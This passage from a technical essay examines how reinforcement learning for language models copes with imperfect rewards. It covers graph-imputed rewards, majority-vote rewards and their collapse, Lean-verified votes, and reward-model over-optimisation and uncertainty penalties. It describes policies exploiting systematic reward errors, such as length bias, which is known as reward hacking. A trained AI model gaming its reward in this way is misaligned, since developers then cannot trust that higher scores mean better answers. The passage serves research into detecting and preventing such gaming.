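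False positives seem to do more harm than false negatives. When Luo and colleagues lowered the cut-off for a reward from 0.5 to 0.3, the larger model's score fell to 75.85, losing nearly all of the gain. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 lowered the score by about half a point.

### Tests on other subjects

The main experiment tested only interpolation, because the labelled questions were a random sample of each benchmark. One benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, consists of school arithmetic problems produced from templates by changing names and numbers. A random split can put one version of a problem in the labelled set and another in the unlabelled set, which makes the task even easier than ordinary interpolation.

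Luo and colleagues also tested the network on three benchmarks that it had not seen, covering competition mathematics, social situations and everyday physics. With the network's rewards, the larger model averaged 66.96, compared with 64.44 using labelled questions alone and 67.19 using true verdicts. The smaller model averaged 62.81, compared with 58.81 and 63.56. These are good results, but the new benchmarks resemble some of the original ten, which included competition mathematics and common-sense questions.

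A harder test removed a whole subject from the network's training data. A network trained only on question answering supplied the rewards for mathematics, and raised the larger model's average mathematics score from 77.36 to 80.79. With a network trained only on mathematics, the average score on question answering rose from 73.95 to 76.80. Leaving out a subject barely affected the network's accuracy on it. Accuracy on mathematics was 84.4% without mathematical training examples, compared with 87.1% in the main experiment. On question answering, it was 82.5% without examples from that subject, compared with 82.2%.

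Removing every question on the same subject made almost no difference to MemReward's network, which is surprising for a method based on similar cases. When Ploton and colleagues removed the nearby forests from their training data, their model lost nearly all of its accuracy. MemReward's network therefore probably relies largely on general signs of a good answer and only partly on the verdicts on similar questions. One such sign might be whether the answer follows the required format. This would fit the untrained policy's low success rate, but the published results do not test it. The graph still seems to help, since a network with the same inputs but no graph was 7 to 13 points less accurate in these tests.

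Most of the rewards came from comparing an answer with a key or running a program's tests, where imputed rewards are least needed. Luo and colleagues tried three other kinds on the larger Qwen model: an AI judge's verdicts on truthfulness, people's preferences between two chatbot replies, and partial credit for overlapping words. With those rewards, MemReward closed 29% to 35% of the gap to full supervision. For human preferences, the score rose from 57.33% to 59.00%, a gain of about eight of the 450 test questions. The models were also small. The largest, Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 74.62 to 77.62 on the ten main benchmarks, compared with 79.39 under full supervision.

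The most important limitation is that Luo and colleagues studied only random errors in the predicted rewards. They leave systematic errors, and a policy that learns to exploit the predictor, to future work. Random flips favour different kinds of answer each time, so they largely cancel out. But a network that overrated confident-sounding answers would push the policy the same way on every question where the eight answers differ in confidence, and using more answers would not remove that error. At a flip rate of 70%, when most rewards pointed the wrong way, the smaller model lost 10 points. Freezing the network keeps the reward from shifting during training, but also prevents the network from learning from the policy's new mistakes.

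### What counts as near

MemReward measures similarity only between questions. Luo and colleagues chose this so that the length or layout of an answer cannot affect which earlier cases the program retrieves. But similar questions can lead to quite different reasoning. In their example of two mathematics questions, one was more similar to its neighbours in wording than the other was (0.65 against 0.46) but less similar in reasoning (0.47 against 0.66).

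Question similarity may be a sensible measure for estimating how well a model does on a set of questions, because questions of the same type tend to be about equally hard. But a graph used to decide which of eight answers deserves a reward needs a measure that places right answers closer to one another than to wrong ones. An ordinary text embedding of the answers won't necessarily do this. In a graph of medical answers built from such embeddings, one of the strongest links would be between Frias's reversed drug-trial instruction and the original.

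Zhu calls the design of a good graph "more of an art than science" and leaves it to people who know the subject. He thinks common similarity measures are useful only between items that are very similar. The first and last messages in an online discussion may share few words, but each message quotes an earlier one, so a path of similar messages connects them. Such a path works only if every link joins cases with the same verdict. Reversing one instruction in an answer can change its verdict but leave it similar enough to the original that the graph links the two and passes on the wrong verdict.

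Zhu's best example uses 5,254 webcam images of ten people in a university lounge, where the task was to name the person in each. No single measure of similarity was reliable, so he used three, depending on how far apart the images were taken. He linked images taken within two seconds of each other because the same person was probably still there. He linked images up to 12 hours apart if the clothing colours were similar. Over longer gaps, when people might have changed their clothes, he linked images with similar faces. A graph of medical answers could likewise use similar wording to find candidate pairs, but link two answers only if they recommend the same treatment for the same condition.

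A developer can also learn the similarity measure from data. For the scanned digits, Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty adjusted the weight of each of the 256 pixels to make the propagated values more decisive. With 92 labelled images and 2,108 unlabelled ones, accuracy at the plain cut-off of 0.5 rose from 94.7% to 98.0%. More decisive values are not always more accurate, so the developer needs to check the results against hidden verified cases. MemReward uses a general-purpose embedding throughout, and Luo and colleagues leave learning a similarity measure suited to rewards for future work.

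## Majority-vote rewards and shared error

MemReward needed answer keys for a fifth of its training questions, but a majority-vote reward needs none because the training program treats the policy's most frequent answer to each question as correct. In a typical run, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 256 questions. The program finds the most common final answer to each question and gives a reward of 1 to every response that reached it and 0 to the rest. GRPO then updates the policy, and the updated policy writes the answers for the next vote.

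With no verified cases, simple kriging would predict the overall mean for every question, with a variance as large as that of the values. A majority vote still gives a definite verdict, and people can easily mistake the share of responses that agree with it for a measure of reliability.

### One question at a time

Suppose a policy gives the right answer to a medical question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. A vote among 15 responses picks the right answer about 21% of the time, and a vote among 65 only about 5%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of error here. The policy's favourite answer may be wrong, which no amount of sampling repairs. Or the sampled majority may differ from the policy's favourite by chance. For a question with two possible answers, m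 responses and a probability p of a right one, the chance of this second error is at most

exp(−2m(p − ½)²),

so it soon disappears as m grows. Without outside supervision, nobody can generally detect the first kind, because a wrong answer with 95% of the votes looks just like a right one.

Training on the majority vote makes the model more likely to give the majority answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that if this answer stays the same from round to round, its probability tends to 1, whether it is right or wrong. They also trained a small model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using a similar reward based on the model's confidence. In 22 cases, training only raised the probability of the answer the model initially preferred.

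Polling several models helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) chose panels of five from 38 models, looking for those whose writing had little structure in common. Under majority vote, these panels gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other panels of similar ability.

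Yet majority-vote training often works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) collected six published comparisons in which it achieved between 55% and 100% of the improvement from training on true answers. When He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong, it still improved on two sets of competition problems outside the training data. Some of this improvement may not come from the votes, since some models improve even under random rewards, as MemReward's coin-toss test showed. But Wilson and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how errors add up across questions.

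### How correlated errors average

Take n errors, each with variance s², and let r be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their sum has n terms equal to s² and n(n − 1) terms equal to rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

s²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

If r is 0, the variance of the average is s²/n, so averaging 256 errors gives 1/256 of the variance of a single one. If r is 0.02, the factor in brackets is 6.1, so the 256 errors average out only as well as about 42 independent ones. Even a million errors would average out no better than 50 independent ones, because the variance never falls below rs². The same formula explains why ten boreholes with correlations of 0.9 were worth only 1.1 independent ones, and why there is a limit to what many similar safety experiments can establish together.

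Wilson and colleagues apply it to training. For each question, the rewards determine a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which to change the model's parameters. GRPO adds the gradients of all the questions in a batch and changes the parameters once. If we treat each gradient as an arrow, with s² the average squared length and r the average alignment between pairs, the squared length of the sum of B gradients is

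Bs²[1 + (B − 1)r].

Dividing by B² gives the formula above. The mathematics is the same as for the boreholes, and it holds for any set of arrows without assuming stationarity. However, using an r measured on one batch to predict the result for a larger one requires both batches to contain similar questions.

The sum of the gradients in a batch of size B eventually grows as B if they share a direction, but only as √B if they don't, because they mostly cancel. A wrong vote therefore does little damage if its effect on the parameters is unrelated to the effects of other wrong votes. It also has little effect on the model's response to its own question. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in that response. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, and the update from the votes still made a right answer more likely on 82%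 of them, according to a first-order calculation.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

To compare voting with true labels, Wilson and colleagues split the update from the votes into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − β)G_true + E,

where E is at right angles to G_true. The number β is the shrinkage, the part of the true update that voting fails to deliver. It acts much like a smaller step size. E is the misdirection, which pushes the model somewhere else. If R is the length of E divided by the length of G_true, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

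(1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²).

Let ε be the share of questions with a wrong majority answer. Let s_e and r_e be the typical length and average alignment of the misdirected parts of their errors, and s_g and r_g the same quantities for the true gradients. Applying the formula for a sum to both gives

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)r_e] / [1 + (B − 1)r_g].

If the errors share no direction, r_e is 0 and R falls towards zero as the batch grows, however often the votes are wrong. If they share one, R never falls below ε(s_e/s_g)√(r_e/r_g). The table gives the cosine between the two updates for an example in which 40% of the votes are wrong, errors and true gradients are equally long, r_g is 0.02 and there is no shrinkage.

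| Questions in the batch | Errors with no shared direction | Errors as aligned as the true gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 256 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Random mistakes only shrink the expected update. If each reward of 0 or 1 flips with probability ε, the expected reward is (1 − 2ε) times the true one, plus a constant that GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's average. At a 20% error rate, the expected update points in the same direction but is 60% as long. By the same arithmetic, the judge that passed 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones reduced a ten-point difference between two models to six points.

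### What the gradients showed

Wilson and colleagues measured these quantities on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using mathematics questions with known answers. Two updates from true labels, computed on separate halves of the questions, had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. To correct for this, the researchers computed three cosines between halves: between a majority-vote update and a true-label update (X), between two true-label updates (Y), and between two majority-vote updates (Z). The ratio X/√(YZ) estimates what X would be with unlimited questions.

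The estimated cosine was between 0.997 and 1.013 on all five models. It can exceed 1 because it is a ratio of noisy estimates. The 95% interval for the smallest Qwen model was 0.988 to 1.006. For the smallest Llama model, the interval's lower bound was 0.921, which allows an angle of up to 23 degrees. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors were no more aligned across questions than gradients from a random reward, although the majority answer was wrong on about two-thirds of the training questions.

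The main comparison left out questions where the responses were all right or all wrong, since true labels give the policy no training signal there. Majority voting often still rewards some responses to these questions. When Wilson and colleagues included them for Qwen3-4B-Base, R rose from 0.43 to 0.75, although the estimated cosine for unlimited questions stayed close to 1, at 0.985. A real training batch contains these questions, so its update differs from the true-label update more than the main comparison suggests.

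The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that deliberately corrupted true labels. One version flipped rewards at random. The other flipped about the same number using a rule based on length, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect responses right.

| Reward (Qwen3-1.7B-Base) | Responses with the wrong reward | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips, 10% | 9.8% | 1.00 |
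| Random flips, 20% | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Length rule, 10% | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| Length rule, 20% | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Length rule, 30% | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

A grader's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to train on. With 20% of rewards wrong, the update may point in the right direction or mostly in other directions, depending on whether the mistakes share a pattern. With about 30% wrong, the length rule pointed the update slightly away from the truth.

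These measurements all come from mathematics, where a model can go wrong in many ways. A medical model that learned an outdated treatment guideline might repeat the same mistake on hundreds of questions. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail on such widely shared misconceptions, but they did not test any. A developer could test for them with a few hundred questions that doctors had answered correctly, since the study used 151 to 636 questions per model.

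### Small errors over many steps

Training on majority votes can lead to a different result than training on true labels, even if every update points in the right direction. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with votes and once with true labels, and tested both versions on 500 held-out problems after 20 steps. Voting raised the accuracy of a single response by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from true labels. But the accuracy of the majority among 64 responses rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting, compared with 84.5% with true labels. The model trained on votes mostly learned to give, in a single response, the answer it would already have reached by majority vote before training.

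Doubling the batch did not close the gap in an earlier test at step 10, which suggests that random misdirection within each step was not the main cause. One possible cause is error that persists from one step to the next. Over nine steps of the voting run, errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the true updates. The accumulated error grew slightly faster than it would in a random walk.

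If errors at different steps have a correlation of 0.030, their shared part outgrows the rest after about 34 steps, by the formula for the variance of a sum. That figure is rough because the correlation might weaken between steps that are further apart. The training runs lasted only 26 steps, too short to show that the errors remain harmless over hundreds. The study also trained only one model, from a family that benefits even from rewards unrelated to correctness.

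Freezing the votes would not be an easy fix. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the responses with the original, untrained model's majority answers. These were right on 33% of questions, almost as often as the current policy's majority answers (35%), but they delivered only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for the current policy's answers.

### When training collapses

Majority-vote rewards do fail in longer training runs. When He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 problems, these rewards at first matched or beat rewards based on true labels. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Changing the settings mostly affected when this happened, and even the most stable combination they tried collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for four rewards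 based on a model's confidence in its own code, with early gains followed by a risk of reinforcing wrong solutions.

In an extreme case, the policy learns to give the same answer to every question. Results also depend on the model's earlier training. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that models with strong earlier training in the subject did much better under weak supervision, including rewards derived from their own outputs.

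He and colleagues also found that the number of training problems matters. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, but training on 512 or more consistently led to rising rewards for wrong answers. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a model of N problems, each with two possible answers. The log-odds of the first answer to problem i are

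zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone and v is a parameter that all the problems share, such as a general preference for short answers. The strength of the sharing is λ. Each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training signal, so a problem settles on its own answer more slowly when there are more problems. But v collects the signal from all of them, and a push on v grows at a rate proportional to λ² that does not depend on N.

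While problems are undecided, a small chance push towards one answer tilts the votes, and the tilted votes push further. With three responses per vote, this feedback works as long as the probability of each answer is between 21% and 79%. Problems that have already settled resist the push. The outcome is therefore a race, and the shared answer wins once the number of problems exceeds roughly

N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)]).

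Here δ is the size of the initial push and a is the problems' initial log-odds. F(a) is the speed at which a problem with those log-odds settles, and F* is the highest speed it can reach. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and initial preferences of 62% to 38%, N_c was about 536. Halving λ raised N_c nearly fivefold.

Ding then tested the mechanism in a small neural network that had to decide which half of a six-digit input had the larger sum. The ordinary network often collapsed to one answer. A version built so that swapping the halves always reversed its answer had no such shared direction, and it never collapsed. Adding a shared bias made the collapse return. This is good causal evidence, though from a toy task. Predictions made before training about whether the network would collapse were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. A bonus for balanced answers kept the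 network from giving only one answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on another pattern unrelated to the task.

Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied questions so that errors cancel, whereas in Ding's model more questions make collapse more likely. Wilson and colleagues measure how far one update strays, while Ding follows what happens when the policy changed by that update supplies the next votes. A shared error too small to change the direction of a single update can still grow as this process repeats. Using few questions avoids the problem mainly because the policy soon becomes certain of its answers to them, after which GRPO has nothing left to reinforce.

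Several remedies change how training uses the vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that GRPO gives weak majorities the most weight. Each response in a majority of two out of eight gets a weight of 1.73, compared with 0.58 for each response in a majority of six. The paper's method gives positive reward only when the vote is sharply concentrated on one answer. Wang and colleagues make more cautious updates when the vote is split. Both remedies reduce the harm from chance majorities, but neither catches a mistake that the policy makes confidently. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) targets the shared direction of the errors by blocking updates to the text of the final answer and adjusting only the reasoning before it.

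### Rewarding only proved answers

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the majority vote to choose which answer to check. The policy writes eight responses to a mathematics problem, and a program translates the problem and the majority answer into Lean and looks for a proof. If it finds one, the responses with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If it doesn't, the method slightly penalises the majority answer and gives the other answers small positive or negative rewards, depending on how common each is among the non-majority responses. Checking one answer per problem takes much less computation than checking every distinct answer.

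The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, code and general tasks.

| Model | Majority vote | JURY-RL | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the majority answer whenever Lean found no proof. This variant scored 28.3, 30.6 and 34.2, which they take as evidence that rewarding unproved majorities speeds up collapse. But the variant rewards the majority whether or not there is a proof, as plain voting does, so the two should have scored about the same. The seven-point gap on the largest model suggests that scores vary a lot between runs, or that the two programs differed in some other way. JURY-RL's lead over voting is at most 2.8 points, so it could be partly due to chance. The training curves are more convincing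 than the scores. On the smallest model, voting quickly reduced the responses to a single dominant answer per problem, while JURY-RL kept them varied.

Lean is reliable, but the translation into Lean can go wrong. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers the system accepted were right, compared with 75.9% for an AI judge. But the system accepted only 88% of the right answers it was given, compared with 96.1% for the judge. If the translator mistranslates one type of problem in the same way every time, its errors are systematic, like the flips by length.

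No program can prove a medical answer correct, but a doctor could replace Lean as the checker for some questions. A developer who can afford 500 checks could have doctors read the majority answer to each of 500 questions. Each check would determine the reward for every response that gave that answer.

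## Learned reward models under optimisation

Checking a majority answer once can determine many rewards only if many responses share a final answer. Two paragraphs of medical advice rarely match, so a program cannot count votes among such responses. For these tasks, developers usually ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model on their choices.

### How one comparison changes other scores

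Most reward models use the formula that Christiano and colleagues applied to clips of robots, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published in 1952. Written with the difference between the two scores, it is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

Training adjusts the scores r to minimise the average of −log P over the choices people made. Adding 5 to every score leaves P unchanged, so comparisons can rank two answers but cannot show that either is good enough to give a patient.

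Each comparison also changes the scores of answers that nobody compared. Take a simple reward model that describes an answer by two numbers, z, and scores it by the weighted sum r = θ·z. The first number is 1 if the answer cites the current treatment guideline and 0 if not, and the second is its length in hundreds of words. A doctor prefers A = (1, 2) to B = (0, 1). One training step then changes the weights θ by

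η × (1 − P) × (z_A − z_B),

where η is the step size. If both weights start at 0, P is 0.5, and with a step size of 1 both weights become 0.5. The score of any third answer C changes by η(1 − P) times z_C·(z_A − z_B), so the answers that gain most are those with the features that set A apart from B. This is how a reward model interpolates. A real one has thousands of features and usually adjusts them during training as well.

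The doctor may have cared only about the guideline, but training gives equal credit to length. An 800-word answer that cites nothing, C = (0, 8), scores 4, while A scores 1.5. The mistake does little harm while the policy writes 100 to 200 words, but a policy trained on these scores will learn to write more.

### Moving to where the score is wrong

Training moves a policy's outputs to wherever the reward model's score is high, including places where the score is wrong and no verified case is near. A geologist's mapping errors, by contrast, don't move the ore. Selecting from a fixed set of mining blocks already causes conditional bias, and training adds to the problem by producing outputs that didn't exist when the developer fitted the reward model.

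Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage done by optimising against a learned reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of them. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy, with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

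To measure how far the outputs had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become, averaged over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. The proxy score kept rising as the divergence grew, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell, a pattern called over-optimisation. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold scores followed

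- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score. Penalising the policy for its KL divergence, a common precaution, had about the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

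Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall if the noise is independent of the gold score and both are normally distributed. In that case, the average gold score rises with the proxy score at the same slope that shrank the winners of the prompt search. That slope is never negative, so more optimisation would always help, though the gold score would rise by less than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation. As the policy leaves the region that the comparisons cover, the proxy score stops tracking the gold score, for instance because longer answers were better in the training data but stop being better beyond some length. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately. The gold standard was itself a model, so the results also leave out mistakes by human labellers.

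Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes it as recurring across training runs, with the training reward still rising while other evaluations peak and then decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar drift in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

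Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws is about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so if a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

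σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

A policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K), regardless of its data. A developer should therefore let K grow roughly as log(pM), because a smaller K wastes data and a larger K risks over-optimisation.

They tested how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and values of M from 600 to 300,000. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M and 57.1% for a line in M. On the fitted curve, adding 5,400 comparisons to 600 raises the peak score more than adding 270,000 to 30,000.

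The theory behind the curve is less convincing than the fit. It assumes independent rewards, which means that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, so the variogram is all nugget and a reward model cannot interpolate. But Aouad and colleagues measured the gains on new answers to 128 new prompts, where a reward model that could not interpolate would have produced no gain. The comparisons also all came from the original policy's answers, so the slow growth shows how much additional labels of the same kind help. Labels on the updated policy's answers may help more.

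### Attaching an uncertainty to a reward

Kriging reports an expected error with every estimate, but an ordinary reward model gives only a score. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compared four ways to add an uncertainty u to the score r:

- **Ensemble of heads.** A fixed language model turns each answer into an embedding, and several small networks with different random starting points each learn to score it. Their average is r and their standard deviation is u.
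- **Ensemble of adapters.** Each member also learns its own small set of changes to the language model, which costs more.
- **Dropout.** A program repeatedly switches off random parts of one network and records how much the score varies.
- **Bayesian last layer.** The embedding z stays fixed, and the final weights θ have a probability distribution instead of single values.

Adding a constant to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, so one ensemble member could score everything 5 points higher than another while agreeing with it on every comparison. To prevent such offsets from inflating u, the study trained the members to keep their scores centred on zero.

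For the Bayesian last layer, the uncertainty has a formula. If the weights start with independent normal distributions of variance 1/λ, then

u² = zᵀH⁻¹z, where H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ,

and the sum runs over all comparisons between a preferred answer z⁺ and a rejected one z⁻. Each comparison reduces the uncertainty in the direction in which its two answers differ. Suppose λ is 1 and doctors have made 99 comparisons between answers that differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so u is 0.1 for an answer at (1, 0) and 1 for an answer at (0, 1).

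This is the simple kriging variance for noisy measurements, with z·z′/λ as the covariance between two answers and a noise variance of 1. The match is exact if the embedding is fixed and the measurements are score differences with normal errors. Real preferences are choices, so the formula is only approximate for them. The exact version weights each comparison by how close the two answers' predicted scores are, but the study omits these weights to save computation. Without them, the uncertainty depends only on which answers people compared and not on which they chose, just as the kriging variance doesn't depend on the measured grades.

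*Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar formula from the embeddings of individual answers. In tests with a known gold reward, the resulting uncertainty estimate tracked the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. The estimate helps show where a reward model is reliable, much as the area of applicability does for a forest map.

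The researchers tuned every method on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons, and tested each one on the RewardBench benchmark. They repeated the training on two other datasets, of 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. Some reward models started from general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and others from models that a company had already trained on 26 million preference pairs.

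They called a prediction confident if the intervals around the two scores did not overlap. With W for the share of correct predictions, CT for the share that were confident and correct, and CF for the share that were confident and wrong, each method's ranking score was

CT / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2W).

A reward model that is right 80% of the time, with 50% of its predictions confident and correct and 5% confident and wrong, scores 0.60 − 0.14 = 0.46.

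The Bayesian last layer ranked highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods with fixed embeddings did much better when they started from a model already trained to predict preferences. When they started from a general-purpose model, they did worse than the two methods that retrain the language model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

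All four methods looked well calibrated. Their predicted preference probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and the error of their upper and lower bounds was below 0.01. But the bounds measure counts an error only when the actual frequency falls outside the bounds, so a method with uselessly wide intervals would score perfectly. More importantly, no policy had optimised the benchmark's answers against these reward models. The researchers deliberately left out reinforcement learning to study the uncertainties in isolation, so their results do not show whether u rises where a policy moves.

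### When every member makes the same mistake

If longer answers were better in nearly all the training comparisons, every reward model in an ensemble can learn to favour length. The models will then all give an 800-word answer a high score. Disagreement between them shows errors that they don't share, such as those from different random starting points, but not errors from the comparisons or the pretrained model that they have in common.

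The formula for correlated errors shows how misleading this can be. Suppose each of five members has an error of variance 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.9. The expected variance among their scores is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.32. But the error of their average has a variance of

(1 + 4 × 0.9) / 5 = 0.92,

a standard deviation of 0.96. The real error is three times what the disagreement suggests, and with 100 members it would still be 0.95. To measure the correlation, a developer needs answers whose true quality is known.

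A Bayesian last layer can still assign low uncertainty to a wrong reward. If the embedding gives Frias's reversed drug-trial instruction almost the same numbers as the original, the two get almost the same reward and the same small uncertainty. If the doctors share an outdated belief, each further comparison lowers the reward model's uncertainty about rewards that reflect that belief.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

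A developer can use the uncertainty u by training on r − ku instead of the reward r, where k sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose answer A has a reward of 2.0 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and answer B has a reward of 2.6 and an uncertainty of 1.0. Without a penalty, B scores higher. With k = 1, A gets 1.9 and B gets 1.6. A scores higher whenever k is above about 0.67.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tried this in best-of-N sampling in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal state on ordinary answers to school arithmetic questions. The second network is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, so its error on a new answer can serve as u. They call this method caution, and it needs no extra labels.

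A Llama model with 3 billion parameters then wrote up to 512 answers to each question. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

| Test questions | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
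| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On one arithmetic question about laundry, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correct solution from 976th to first. It matters what the second network learns to reproduce. When Yu and colleagues used a randomly initialised network as the target instead of the reward model's internal state, accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9% with the best penalty strength, compared with 81.0% for caution.

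The penalty clearly reduced over-optimisation in all three tests. But in the two harder ones, ignoring the reward worked better than combining it with the penalty. Without the reward, the program chose the most typical answer, which resembles taking a majority vote and fails in the same way when the model's typical answer is wrong.

Penalties can also discard good answers because they are new. Suppose B recommends a better treatment that appears in none of the comparisons. Its true reward might be 3, but the penalty would make the program choose the worse answer. Yu and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method, which kept the chosen answers, as a group, close to the model's ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues add that too large a penalty can prevent training from finding the right direction.

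Zhang and colleagues penalise uncertainty about the policy's average reward instead of penalising each answer separately. In the example with 99 comparisons, two answers at (0, 1) and (0, −1) each have an uncertainty of 1. But an error in the second weight raises one score by as much as it lowers the other, so their average reward has no uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues proved that this approach is less conservative than penalising every answer, and report that it produced better policies on dialogue and summarisation. It suits a developer who cares about the average, but a patient who receives only the answer at (0, 1) is still exposed to all of that answer's uncertainty.

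### Scores for unfinished solutions

Some reward models score each step of a solution instead of the finished answer. The score estimates the chance that a policy continuing from that step will reach a correct answer. The training labels come from running a policy from each step several times, while a program records how often it succeeds. The true value of a step therefore depends on which policy continues from it.

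Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of such a score accordingly. Let q₁ be the success rate of the policy that produced the labels and q₂ that of the policy now in use. Then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

They call the first part of the error reward-model uncertainty and the second policy uncertainty. Suppose the reward model gives a step a score of 0.85, the labelling policy succeeds from that step 80% of the time, and a weaker policy succeeds 50% of the time. The total error for the weaker policy is 0.35, of which 0.05 comes from the reward model and 0.30 from the change of policy.

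Both parts appeared in tests on mathematics problems with images. The errors centred on zero for held-out problems of familiar kinds when the policy was similar to the one used for labelling. They were much larger on a geometry collection left out of training. When a weaker model continued the solutions, the scores were too high on average, even for familiar kinds of problems.

The second part is mostly an error that all members of an ensemble share, so "uncertainty" is a misleading name for it. The members all learn from the labelling policy's success rates, so they can agree perfectly on a score that is too high for the current policy. A developer could measure this part directly by letting the current policy continue from a sample of steps.

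Qiao and colleagues instead correct the scores in two stages. A network gives more weight to the ensemble members it predicts will be most reliable for a given step. A formula then multiplies each member's weight by exp(−r/β), which favours low scores. With three equally reliable members at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and β = 0.2, the combined score falls from 0.70 to 0.58. If all three scores were 0.9, the combined score would stay at 0.9.

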